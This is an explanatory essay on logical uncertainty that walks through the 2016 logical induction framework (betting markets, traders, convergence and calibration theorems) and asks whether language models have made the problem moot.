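# Did logical induction settle logical uncertainty, and have language models made the question moot?

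## What logical uncertainty is and what would count as solving it

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from premises one already accepts, or about what a known program will output. Resolving it takes more computation, not more observation. In September 2016 five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, published logical induction, a computable method of assigning probabilities to such claims. Language models have since learned to attach confidence to mathematical claims without using any such theory. Whether logical induction settled the problem, and whether language models have made it moot, depend on how the problem is defined.

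Suppose a computer runs a program that prints the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi. You can read the code, and the program takes no input and involves no chance. Most people would still give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1 in 10. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses this digit as an example and points out that nothing about it is random. Nobody can look it up, though, because the record computation of pi reached only 314 trillion digits, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁴, after about 102 days, as *Can π generate itself?* (Razeto and Rossi, 2026) describes. The figure of 1 in 10 would be the right long-run frequency if pi were normal, meaning that every block of digits turns up as often as it would in a random sequence, but as of August 2026 nobody had proved that it is. Razeto and Rossi used the known digits as the random numbers in a simulation and found no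 detectable bias, which is evidence about a mathematical fact but not a proof of it.

Number theorists reason the same way about primes. Before testing a large number N for divisors, they can reasonably estimate the chance that it is prime as 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N. For a number near 10¹⁰⁰, that is about 1 in 230.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty using a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. If the input came from a coin toss you missed, thinking won't help and you have to go and look. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, you are uncertain only because you haven't done the calculation. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of observations, covers the coin toss but not the digit, where thinking alone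 should change your probabilities.

Unproved conjectures raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Garrabrant and colleagues opened their paper with two examples, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the function that governs how the primes are spread, and the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The first has since been proved. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found working with the company's language model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

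The twin prime conjecture, by contrast, is still open. It says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Yitang Zhang showed in 2013 that some finite gap between consecutive primes occurs infinitely often, and in August 2026 Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, lowered the best bound on that gap from 246 to 240. By October, *Clusters of primes revisited* (2026) listed a preprint with a bound of 236. The 2016 paper also gives Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as an open claim. It was still open in August 2026, when *An intermediate conjecture between Goldbach and Dubner* (2026) cited a check of every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Garrabrant and colleagues asked how much Zhang's theorem should raise confidence in the twin prime conjecture, and concluded that probability theory lacks the tools to answer. The same question applies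 to the fall from 246 to 240 and to the Goldbach check.

### Why the laws of probability leave no room for it

The trouble comes from coherence, the requirement that a set of probabilities agree with the laws of probability and logic. Yuan states it as three rules: a trivially true sentence has probability 1, equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and P(B) = P(B and A) + P(B and not A) for any A and B.

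Suppose A implies B. Then "B and A" is equivalent to A, so the third rule becomes P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). The last term cannot be negative, so P(A) ≤ P(B). For example, if rain implies wet streets, wet streets are at least as likely as rain.

Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If B is true, a long but routine calculation proves it from the axioms of arithmetic. A conditional whose conclusion is provable is itself provable, so "if A, then B" is a theorem. Hence P(A) ≤ P(B), and because P(A) is 1, P(B) must be 1 too. If B is false, the same argument gives its negation probability 1, so P(B) must be 0. The sensible answer of 1 in 10 is therefore incoherent in both cases.

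The same argument applies beyond pi. A coherent reasoner must be as certain of every theorem, however hard to prove, as it is of 1 + 1 = 2, and equally certain of every true statement about what a halting program outputs. The assumption that a reasoner already sees every logical consequence of its beliefs is called logical omniscience. A coherent reasoner can still be unsure of sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, but the axioms determine every digit of pi.

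A well-known argument for keeping the laws of probability is that a reasoner who breaks them will accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti treated a probability as the price at which a person will buy or sell a bet. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the digit is even, another pays $1 if it is odd, and a reasoner gives each outcome a probability of 60 per cent. A bookie sells the reasoner both tickets at 60 cents each. The reasoner pays $1.20, collects $1 on the winning ticket, and loses 20 cents whatever the digit is. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and coherent prices make it impossible.

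The reasoner can defeat this bookie by moving to 50 per cent each. But suppose another bookie has computed the digit, found it even, and buys the "even" ticket from the reasoner for 50 cents. The reasoner must pay out $1 and so loses 50 cents. This loss was as unavoidable as the first, because the digit could not have been odd. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the observation that a bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. An obvious repair is to limit the bookies as well, and require safety only against those who compute efficiently. The 2016 criterion grew out of that idea.

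### Proposals before September 2016

The problem is much older than the interest in AI. In Garrabrant and colleagues' history, I. J. Good recognised in 1950 that coherent probabilities require logical omniscience, and proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. In 1964, Haim Gaifman gave the formal definition of coherence that later authors used, but it describes where a reasoner's beliefs should end up, not how they should get there. In 1967, Ian Hacking weakened both coherence and the Dutch book condition, requiring P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Paul Christiano took a similar line in 2014. Their approach removes the contradiction but leaves open the main question of which probabilities to assign before the proof arrives.

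In 2012, Abram Demski proposed an algorithm for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) uses a variant of it. The algorithm draws programs at random, favouring short ones, and treats their output as claims about which sentences are true. It keeps the claims that are consistent with everything accepted so far and discards the rest. A sentence's probability is the chance that it belongs to the theory this process eventually builds. No program can compute that probability exactly, but a program can compute approximations that converge to it, and the limiting probabilities are coherent. However, the approximations could give a theorem any probability until a proof was found, and 1 afterwards, and still converge. Convergence alone is therefore no use to someone who wants to predict what a program will do without running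 it.

In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a probability distribution over logical sentences with properties that Garrabrant and colleagues call quite desirable. Will Sawin and Demski then proved that no program can approximate it.

Scott Garrabrant and changing groups of co-authors took the last two steps. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) dealt with frequencies. It considered the numbers 3↑ⁿ3, where one arrow means exponentiation and each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation. With one arrow the number is 27, with two it is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and with three it is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, whose first digit nobody is likely ever to know. Powers of 3 obey Benford's law, so about 30.1 per cent of them start with a 1 (the exact proportion is log₁₀ 2). If these particular powers behave like the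 rest, then that is the only reasonable probability for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1". A program passes the Benford test if its probabilities for that sentence approach log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

A programmer could write the figure into the program, so the paper also sets a more general test. It requires a program to find the right frequency in every easily recognised sequence of claims whose pattern of true and false no fast program can tell from the tosses of a biased coin. The paper's algorithm passes this test. Roughly, it compares each candidate probability with the observed frequencies in classes of earlier claims that short programs pick out, and settles on the candidate that fits best. The paper leaves open whether the algorithm's probabilities converge for claims that are neither provable nor refutable, and whether any program could pass the general test and also converge to a coherent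 set of probabilities.

*Inductive Coherence* dealt with relations between claims. Its main condition concerns three lists of claims that a program can write out in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the position on the list. If exactly one of the three claims at each position is provably true, the sum of their probabilities must approach 1 further down the lists, even where the proofs are impractically long. A reasoner that meets this condition therefore comes to give high probability to any list of theorems that can be written out this quickly, without waiting for the proofs. Demski's algorithm, suitably modified, meets the condition and is coherent in the limit. But the condition does not mention frequencies, so it does not lead a reasoner to give 10 per cent probability to each possible value of an unpredictable digit. By the middle of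 2016, separate algorithms could learn frequencies and logical relations.

### What people have asked of a good reasoner

Garrabrant and colleagues name as a major obstacle that nobody knows what a satisfactory solution would look like. In its place researchers have drawn up desiderata, properties that a good reasoner intuitively ought to have, and the 2016 paper collects seventeen of them. These seven matter most for what follows:

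- Computability. A program must be able to produce the probabilities and go on refining them.
- Coherence in the limit. Given unlimited time, the probabilities should settle on values that obey the laws, with 1 for theorems and 0 for contradictions.
- Approximate coherence. The reasoner should respect logical relations before it can settle the claims involved. If one claim says that a program outputs 0 on the input 7 and another says that it outputs 1, the two probabilities should add up to no more than 1 before anyone runs the program. A reasoner who gave both claims 100 per cent until the run finished could still be coherent in the limit.
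- Statistical patterns. Where the reasoner knows nothing more specific, the probability should match the rate at which similar claims are true, as with the digits of pi.
- Calibration. Of the claims to which the reasoner gives 30 per cent, about 30 per cent should turn out true. If 80 per cent do, the reasoner is unreliable.
- Non-dogmatism. Only a proof or a refutation justifies a probability stuck at 1 or 0. The worry comes from Bayes' theorem, under which no evidence can ever move a belief away from either extreme.
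- Introspection. The reasoner should know what its own probabilities are. The authors are lukewarm about the strong form of this one, since it is unclear where knowing that one knows should stop.

The other ten include trust in one's own future beliefs, resistance to Dutch books in practice, efficiency, the ability to direct effort towards claims that bear on a decision, and the proper use of old evidence. David Corfield, who has written on Bayesian reasoning in mathematics, gave an example of the last in a comment under Yuan's post. You have worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and are 50 per cent sure of it. A friend points out that with the height set to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. You already knew the area of a ring, but the remark makes you more confident in your formula. Corfield puts at 10 per cent the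 chance that the formula is wrong and still passes this check, so Bayes' theorem gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent. To be useful to a working mathematician, a theory of logical uncertainty would have to at least partly explain where the 50 and the 10 come from.

No method can have all seventeen properties, because some of them conflict. Gaifman also wanted a reasoner's belief in a universal claim to approach certainty as the reasoner sees more of its instances, but no computable method that is coherent in the limit can meet this demand. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm meets the first twelve desiderata on their list, which include the seven above. It fails on efficiency and on directing effort, and they call it a partial solution.

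### Language models and three separate questions

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. At each step it computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might follow. One can ask it whether a claim is true and read off the probability of the answer "true", or ask it to state a percentage. Either figure is the model's confidence in the claim, learned in training without anyone having to write a rule for logical uncertainty. A model will give such a figure in seconds for a claim about a distant digit of pi or for Goldbach's conjecture, but experiments are needed to find out how far to trust it.

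This is the basis for the claim that language models have made the subject moot. On this view, training now produces usable confidence in unproved statements, so we no longer need a formal theory of what that confidence should be.

The meaning of the claim depends on what the theory was for. One purpose was to find out whether any computable reasoner can meet the accepted standards for reasoning about unproved claims. The open problem of 2015 is a precise version of this question. A theorem can settle such a question permanently, although someone may accept the proof and still think the standards are too weak or badly chosen. Researchers set the question aside if they stop proposing and testing standards. Calling it moot can only mean that the answer no longer matters, because building a well-trained model doesn't prove or refute a theorem about all computable reasoners.

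The finite-resources question asks which probabilities a reasoner should give now, with the computation it has. Corfield's 10 per cent is an example, as is the weight to put on a fall from 246 to 240. Settling the question would take a method that produces good probabilities with a feasible amount of computation. By their own account, Garrabrant and colleagues left it aside. They describe their algorithm as impractical, and its guarantees are asymptotic, meaning they concern what happens eventually and don't necessarily bound how long it takes. If trained models already produced probabilities as good as any feasible method could, the search for such a method would be moot in a fairly strong sense.

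The application question is whether a theory of logical uncertainty helps people build, check or understand real AI systems. The evidence is whether people have used it for these purposes. Lack of use doesn't show that the theory couldn't help, because engineers may leave it aside for being too slow or because they have never heard of it. The question would be moot only if the theory offered no benefit for a system whose confidence people rely on, even when they want to know whether that confidence is justified.

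## What the 2016 theorem proves

Garrabrant and colleagues made precise the idea that betting prices need to be safe only against bookies who compute efficiently, and proved that a program can set such prices. For any computable source of theorems, some program can price every mathematical sentence, day after day, so that no efficient betting strategy makes unlimited money at limited risk. Most of their other results hold for any program that meets this criterion.

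### Prices, proofs and traders

The setting is a formal language such as that of Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. On each day n, the reasoner publishes a price list Pₙ, which gives every sentence a rational number between 0 and 1. If Pₙ(A) is 0.75, anyone can buy shares in A from the reasoner, or sell them to it, at 75 cents each. A share is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false, so the price can be read as a probability. A market is the sequence P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, which a program must be able to compute.

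The paper describes a reasoner that records its beliefs in a spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a new column for each day. Recording the beliefs separates what the reasoner believes from what it could work out. Most people see at once that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true. With forty ones they have to stop and count, and until they do, the cell for that sentence may hold an inaccurate probability.

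Proved sentences come from a deductive process, which is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃, ..., each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ consists of every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Another way to picture the process is as a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The reasoner observes this process and tries to assign probabilities to sentences long before they appear in it.

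The paper uses worlds to value shares in sentences that the process has not yet reached. A world marks every sentence as true or false. It is propositionally consistent with Dₙ if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". For example, no such world can make "A and B" true and A false, but one can contain a wrong digit of pi unless Dₙ rules out that digit by this simple kind of logic. The requirement has to be weak because a program can check it for any finite list of sentences, whereas no program can check in general whether a sentence is consistent with the axioms of arithmetic. The worlds that meet the requirement on day n are the ones still plausible on that day.

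A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n sets how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, as a function of all prices up to and including that day's. Some program must be able to write out the strategy in time polynomial in n. A simple trader compares A with "not not A". If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 55, the trader buys 0.15 shares of A and sells 0.15 shares of "not not A", for a profit of 0.15 × 15 = 2.25 cents. The two holdings cancel out in every plausible world, so the profit is certain and doesn't depend on whether A is true or what it means.

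The number of shares a trader buys or sells must also vary continuously with the prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at 50 or above, the reasoner would lose money at any price. At 49 cents, for example, the sentence would be true and buyers would collect $1, while at 50 cents it would be false and sellers would keep the 50 cents. But a continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can publish that price. In effect, traders see prices with only finite precision.

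A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence enters the deductive process on day 10. On day 9, the sentence is still false in some plausible world, and in that world the trader has lost $4.50. From day 10, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader is worth $5 on day 10 and $500 on day 1,000, and its losses never exceed $4.50.

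The shares never have to pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" enters the deductive process, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least $10. If the reasoner kept offering those prices, the trader could repeat the purchase forever.

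A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader that can write its strategies in polynomial time exploits it. A trader can still win a great deal, provided its winnings eventually stop growing. The framework also works with other time limits. Limiting traders to time proportional to n², for example, would produce a less capable reasoner that runs faster.

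### Why prices have to settle

The simplest consequence of the criterion is that the price of every sentence converges. The argument uses a trader that buys one share of A when the price falls below 40 cents, sells it when the price rises above 60 cents, and never holds more than one share. Here are its first six days in a market that cannot make up its mind:

| Day | Price of A | Trade | Net worth if A is false | Net worth if A is true |
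|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | none | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| 2 | $0.38 | buys | −$0.38 | $0.62 |
| 3 | $0.55 | none | −$0.38 | $0.62 |
| 4 | $0.64 | sells | $0.26 | $0.26 |
| 5 | $0.35 | buys | −$0.09 | $0.91 |
| 6 | $0.61 | sells | $0.52 | $0.52 |

The trader earns at least 20 cents each time the price swings from below 40 cents to above 60, whether or not A is true. It can never be down by more than 40 cents, the most it could have paid for its first share. After 1,000 swings it is up at least $199.60 in every world, even if it has just bought another share. If the swings never ended, the trader would exploit the market, so in a logical inductor they must end. The same argument works for any other pair of thresholds, however close together, so the price crosses every gap only finitely often and must converge.

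The rule of one share at a time limits the trader's possible losses. Without it, a trader might buy 10 shares on the first swing, 100 on the next and 1,000 on the one after. It would profit each time, but its possible losses would grow with its stakes. Its net worth would then have no lower limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

This trader also breaks the continuity rule, since it buys nothing at 40 cents but a whole share just below. The trader in the paper's proof phases its orders in. With these thresholds, it would start buying below 45 cents and have its full share by 40, so at 42 cents it would buy 60 per cent of whatever part of a share it doesn't yet hold. It would sell in the same gradual way between 55 and 60 cents. This lowers the guaranteed profit on a full swing from 20 cents to 10, but the total profit would still grow without limit if the swings never stopped.

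### Building prices that no trader can exploit

The next step is to prove that logical inductors exist. This is difficult because there are infinitely many traders, and their orders depend on the prices the reasoner is trying to set. Garrabrant and colleagues merge all the traders into one, then choose each day's prices in response to that trader's strategy.

The construction first lists the traders. There is no general method for telling which programs run in polynomial time, so it lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. For each pair, the trader's strategy on day n is found by running the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program outputs a valid strategy in time, the trader uses it that day. Otherwise, the trader does nothing. Every trader on the list is therefore efficient, and the list includes every efficient trader.

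Some of these traders would lose without limit, and a merged trader that included them might do the same. A routine called the Budgeter therefore gives each trader a budget of b dollars. It shrinks an order if the loss in some plausible world would exceed what the trader has left. Suppose a trader has a budget of $5 and, in some plausible world, has lost $3 and would lose another $4 on today's order. The Budgeter halves the order so that it would lose only the remaining $2. If a trader has used up its budget in any plausible world, it makes no more trades. A trader whose losses never reach the budget trades as before. An exploiting trader has bounded losses by definition, so there is some whole-dollar budget that never changes its trades.

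The construction then combines every trader at every budget into a single trader, called the trading firm. Trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets the weight 2^(−k−b), so traders later in the list and those with larger budgets count for less. With these weights, the most the firm can lose is $2, which happens if every member loses its whole budget. Suppose the tenth trader would exploit the market with a budget of $5. Its weight is 2⁻¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768, so it has to win $65,536 before its contribution is sure to cover the firm's maximum loss. An exploiting trader's possible winnings have no upper limit, so the firm's don't either. The firm therefore exploits the market if any efficient trader does. To keep each day's calculation finite, trader k starts trading only on day k, and budgets too large to make any difference are combined into a single term.

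The last step is to find prices at which the firm cannot gain. With only one sentence to price, if the firm buys 0.6 − x shares at price x, it buys below 60 cents, sells above 60 cents, and does nothing at 60 cents, so 60 cents is the price to publish. If the firm would buy at any price, the right price is $1, because a share is worth at most $1 and buying it for $1 cannot make a profit. If the firm would always sell, the right price is zero. For many sentences at once, the paper defines a rule that raises the price of whatever the firm would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, while keeping every price between zero and $1. The firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, so the rule is continuous too, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, any shares the firm buys are priced at $1 and any it sells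 are priced at zero, so it cannot gain.

Brouwer's theorem shows that such prices exist but doesn't give a way to compute them, and they may not be rational numbers. The algorithm therefore tries lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever is true. Rational prices close enough to the fixed point meet this condition, so the search always ends. The firm's total gains are then at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or $1. The firm therefore does not exploit the market, so no efficient trader does.

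In this algorithm, proofs affect the prices only through the budgets. The search for prices covers every world, including those that Dₙ has already excluded. When a sentence enters the deductive process, the worlds in which it is false are no longer plausible. This raises the worst-case wealth of a trader who has bought the sentence, so the Budgeter lets that trader place larger orders. It does not loosen the limit for a trader who sold the sentence. The firm's orders therefore shift towards buying the proved sentence, which pushes its price up. Nothing built into the algorithm represents what the sentences are about. If the sentences are numbered, it receives only items such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true".

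### Patterns, unpredictable digits and open sentences

The paper's other theorems hold for every logical inductor, provided the axioms are consistent and the deductive process eventually includes everything that follows from them. Many of the proofs, like the one for convergence, describe a trader who would make unlimited money if the inductor lacked the property being proved.

The settled price of a sentence is its limiting probability, written P∞, and the limiting probabilities are coherent. Suppose the price of a theorem settled at 95 cents. A trader could wait until the deductive process had listed the theorem, then buy a share every day and gain about 5 cents each time. So the price of a theorem must go to 1, and by a similar argument the price of a refutable sentence must go to 0. Similar trades force the price of "A or B" to equal the sum of their prices in the limit when A and B exclude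 each other. Gaifman showed that these conditions are enough for coherence.

Demski's 2012 algorithm was already coherent in the limit, and even a reasoner who merely waits for each proof ends up giving every theorem a probability of 1. Logical inductors add what the paper calls learning in a timely manner. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove that it always does. For each input n, the sentence "the output on n is 0, 1 or 2" is provable and easy to write down, but the proof consists of running the program, which might take 10ⁿ days. The probability that any logical inductor gives sentence n on day n tends to 1, so for large n it is nearly certain that the sentence is true long before the program finishes.

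The proof uses a trader who buys a share in one of these sentences when it costs less than 95 cents, waits for the process to confirm it, and then looks for the next bargain. The trader earns at least 5 cents each round and never risks more than $1. If bargains kept turning up, the trader would exploit the market. The definition of exploitation sets no deadline, so the wait can be any length, but this also means the theorem doesn't give a date by which the prices become good. "Logical Induction" compares the reasoner to G. H. Hardy, who, after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas, could reasonably start to believe the rest.

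The same holds for relations between sentences. If each position in a list holds three sentences and exactly one is true, their prices on the matching day add up to nearly 1. If exactly three out of seven are true, the prices add up to nearly 3, even while the reasoner has no idea which three. This covers the main condition of *Inductive Coherence*, an earlier 2016 paper that needed a separate algorithm to meet it.

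The digits of pi require the other skill, learning frequencies. Known programs compute the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n, so an efficient trader could compute the answer. The paper therefore uses digit number Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that nobody could compute the digit for any but the smallest n. Suppose that these digits are unpredictable, meaning that whenever an efficient method selects infinitely many of the sentences "digit number Ack(n, n) is a 7", even using the market's prices as a guide, 10 per cent of the selected sentences are true in the long run. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 10 cents.

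To see why, imagine that the price kept dropping below 8 cents. A trader could buy on those days and, since 10 per cent of its shares would pay $1, gain at least 2 cents a share on average. If the price kept rising above 12 cents, the trader would sell instead. The proof limits the trader's unresolved shares to one in total, so that it doesn't build up large debts before they are resolved. Nobody has proved that these digits are unpredictable, so the argument assumes it. The price of each individual sentence still goes to 0 or 1 once the deductive process decides it.

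One reasoner can therefore learn both logical relations and frequencies. *New paper*, the September 2016 announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says the researchers had been surprised that their simple algorithms for the two tasks seemed quite incompatible. Garrabrant arrived at logical induction while looking for a way to do both at once.

The theorem guarantees calibration only if the fraction of true sentences settles down. Among the sentences in an easily written list to which a logical inductor gives about 80 per cent on the matching day, that fraction then settles at about 80 per cent. But it may never settle. In the paper's example, sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit decides whether a whole block is true. A probability of 50 per cent is right for each sentence, but at the end of a long true block,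 nearly all the 50 per cent forecasts so far will have come true.

The limiting probability of an open sentence, one that the axioms neither prove nor refute, lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of such a sentence fell towards 0. A trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on one share once the price fell below 50 cents, 25 cents on another once it fell below 25 cents, and so on, buying as many shares as it liked for a total of $1. Since the axioms never refute the sentence, some plausible world always makes it true, and in that world every share is worth $1. The trader would exploit the market, so the price must stay above some positive level in the long run. That level can be lower for sentences that take a longer program to write out. A logical inductor can still give an open sentence a probability of 0 on any particular day, because mispricing it on finitely many days can lose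 only a finite amount.

The consistency of Peano arithmetic is one of these open sentences. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that the axioms, if consistent, cannot prove their own consistency. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to their consistency, given proofs from those axioms, does not tend to 1 either. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to there being no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols does tend to 1.

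Alan Turing proved that no program can decide in every case whether another program will stop, and a logical inductor doesn't get round this. But given an efficiently generated list of programs that all stop, it learns to assign a probability close to 1 to each of them stopping. If none of the programs on the list ever stops, it learns to assign a probability close to 1 to the nth program running for longer than f(n) steps, for any computable function f. The second result holds even where the axioms are too weak to prove that a program never stops.

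### Beliefs about its own beliefs

The language of arithmetic can describe computer programs, and the reasoner is a program, so some sentences are about its own prices. A logical inductor learns to get easily written lists of such sentences right. If the price of a sentence on day n is well inside the range from 60 to 70 cents, then on that same day the reasoner gives a probability near 1 to the sentence stating that the price is in that range. When the price is close to either end of the range, the reasoner may be unsure which side it is on.

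Sentences that contradict their own prices are the hard case. For each n, a standard construction of Gödel's gives a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If the reasoner priced these sentences at 75 cents or less on infinitely many of these days, the sentences for those days would be true, and a trader could buy them for a profit of at least 25 cents each. If it priced them at 85 cents or more on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be false, and a trader could profit by selling them. So the prices must converge to 80 cents. Whether a given sentence is true then depends on whether its price is slightly below 80 cents, and the traders' limited precision keeps them from betting on that.

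For comparison, "Logical Induction" describes a friend with a very accurate brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that your confidence in this very claim will be below 80 per cent at ten o'clock tomorrow. If you become sure the claim is true, your confidence is above 80 per cent, which makes it false. If you become sure it is false, your confidence is below 80 per cent, which makes it true. You end up so close to 80 per cent that you cannot guess what the scanner will show.

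Logical inductors also trust their future beliefs. Suppose a rule assigns a later day to each day n, such as day n² or day 2ⁿ. As n grows, the reasoner's probability for the nth sentence on day n approaches its current estimate of the sentence's price on the later day. This estimate is the average of the possible prices, weighted by how likely the reasoner thinks each one is. If the reasoner priced a sentence at 40 cents today while firmly and correctly expecting a price of 60 cents later, a trader could profit by buying now and selling then. Probability theory guarantees something similar for changes of mind that come from new evidence, and in a logical inductor the guarantee also covers those that come from further thought.

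A stronger theorem shows that a logical inductor comes to trust its own future confidence. Asked how likely a sentence is, given that its future price will be above 95 cents, it eventually answers at least 95 per cent, even if it now thinks the sentence improbable. This kind of trust would be a mistake for some paradoxical sentences, such as one that is true exactly when its future price is below 50 cents. Given that the price will be 50 cents or more, this sentence is false, and the inductor's answer is close to zero. Given only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the answer is about 50 per cent. The paper allows for such sentences by stating the condition with the same kind of gradual threshold that the traders use.

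### Prediction outside mathematics

Garrabrant and his co-authors also compare logical inductors with the best-known ideal for predicting observations rather than mathematical sentences. Ray Solomonoff introduced this ideal in 1964, and later authors developed it as the universal semimeasure, M. Suppose a computer that can run any program is given an endless series of coin tosses as its program. For any string of zeros and ones, M is the probability that the computer's output starts with that string. A particular 20-bit program comes up about once in a million tries, and a particular 40-bit program about once in a trillion, so M favours strings that short programs can produce. A million tosses of a fair coin would produce all zeros with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. M gives that string a vastly higher probability, because a very short program prints nothing but zeros. M is called a semimeasure because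 some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than one.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, describes M as predicting at least as well as any computable predictor, up to a constant amount of error. No program can compute M.

To use a logical inductor for this kind of prediction, one adds to the language an endless list of true-or-false symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on that do not appear in the axioms. Any string of zeros and ones then corresponds to a sentence about the first few symbols, and so has a limiting probability. The theorem is that these limiting probabilities dominate the universal semimeasure M, meaning that for some positive constant C, the limiting probability of every string is at least C times the value M gives it.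 If C were 1/1,000 and forecasts were scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the limiting probabilities would fall behind M by at most about ten bits in total, however long the sequence. The guarantee applies to the limiting probabilities, which the daily prices approach but which no program can compute exactly.

However, no constant multiple of M is at least as large as the logical inductor's limiting probability on every string. For example, the limiting probabilities assign positive probability to the set of all consistent ways to settle every question that Peano arithmetic leaves open, while M assigns that set zero. So writing true and false sentences as a string of ones and zeros and predicting it with M does not produce a logical inductor.

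The method's basic facts don't have to be mathematical. Garrabrant and colleagues note that these facts could be the bits of a webcam image, or a mixture of webcam bits and arithmetic. With a mixture, a single reasoner could learn from observation and proof at the same time.

### The authors' verdict

"Logical Induction" set out to meet only two of its seventeen desiderata, that a program can compute the probabilities and that nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice. Ten more then followed. The paper presents this as evidence that its criterion captures a portion of good reasoning under limited deduction, much as the case for ordinary probability theory rests partly on how much follows from avoiding Dutch books. It also acknowledges ample room for disagreement about how well the algorithm meets some of the twelve, since several hold only in the long run. The many good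 consequences suggest that the criterion is a good one, but how strongly they do so depends on how much one values consequences of this type.

"Logical Induction" states that its algorithm is not meant for use. It compares the algorithm to Solomonoff's predictor, which nobody can run but whose basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in practical statistics. Its authors hoped that logical induction would lead to practical methods too. They noted that a trader, unlike an expert, need not predict anything. It can improve the prices by correcting one small inconsistency, as the trader in A and "not not A" does. They suggested that others take a limited subject and a set of very fast traders, find roughly stable prices by standard numerical methods, and see whether the result respects logical patterns.

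*Logical Induction* also predicts that the theory will be useful even if no one runs the algorithm. Economists and game theorists could replace the logically omniscient agents in their models with logical inductors. Designers of AI systems that reason about programs, or about themselves, could relate their approximations to an ideal known to behave well.

"Logical Induction" acknowledges several limitations. A logical inductor cannot focus its computation on one chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It also handles old evidence poorly. It finds new theories only by working through every efficient way of spotting a pattern, which does little to explain how a mathematician should weigh a new argument like the one in Corfield's example. In 1993, mathematicians could reason sensibly about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, but the paper gives no guarantee that a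 logical inductor's answers to such questions are reasonable, because the limiting probability of the supposition is zero. The introduction calls logical induction a "partial solution" and describes the algorithm's account of logical uncertainty as theoretically interesting but "ultimately impractical".

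## What theory shows about the limits of the result

The theorems about logical inductors describe how their prices behave eventually. Relying on a price also requires knowing how long to wait for it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can calculate that wait for every sentence. Their proof covers all logical inductors, including any better designed than the one they built.

### Why no program can say how long to wait

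Suppose a program could set deadlines. Given a sentence and a margin of error, it outputs a day from which the sentence's price must stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. For a sentence A and a margin of 25 cents, the program might output day 1,000,000, which would mean that if A is a theorem, its price is above 75 cents on every later day. The program doesn't have to determine whether A is a theorem, and if A isn't one, the deadline doesn't restrict its price.

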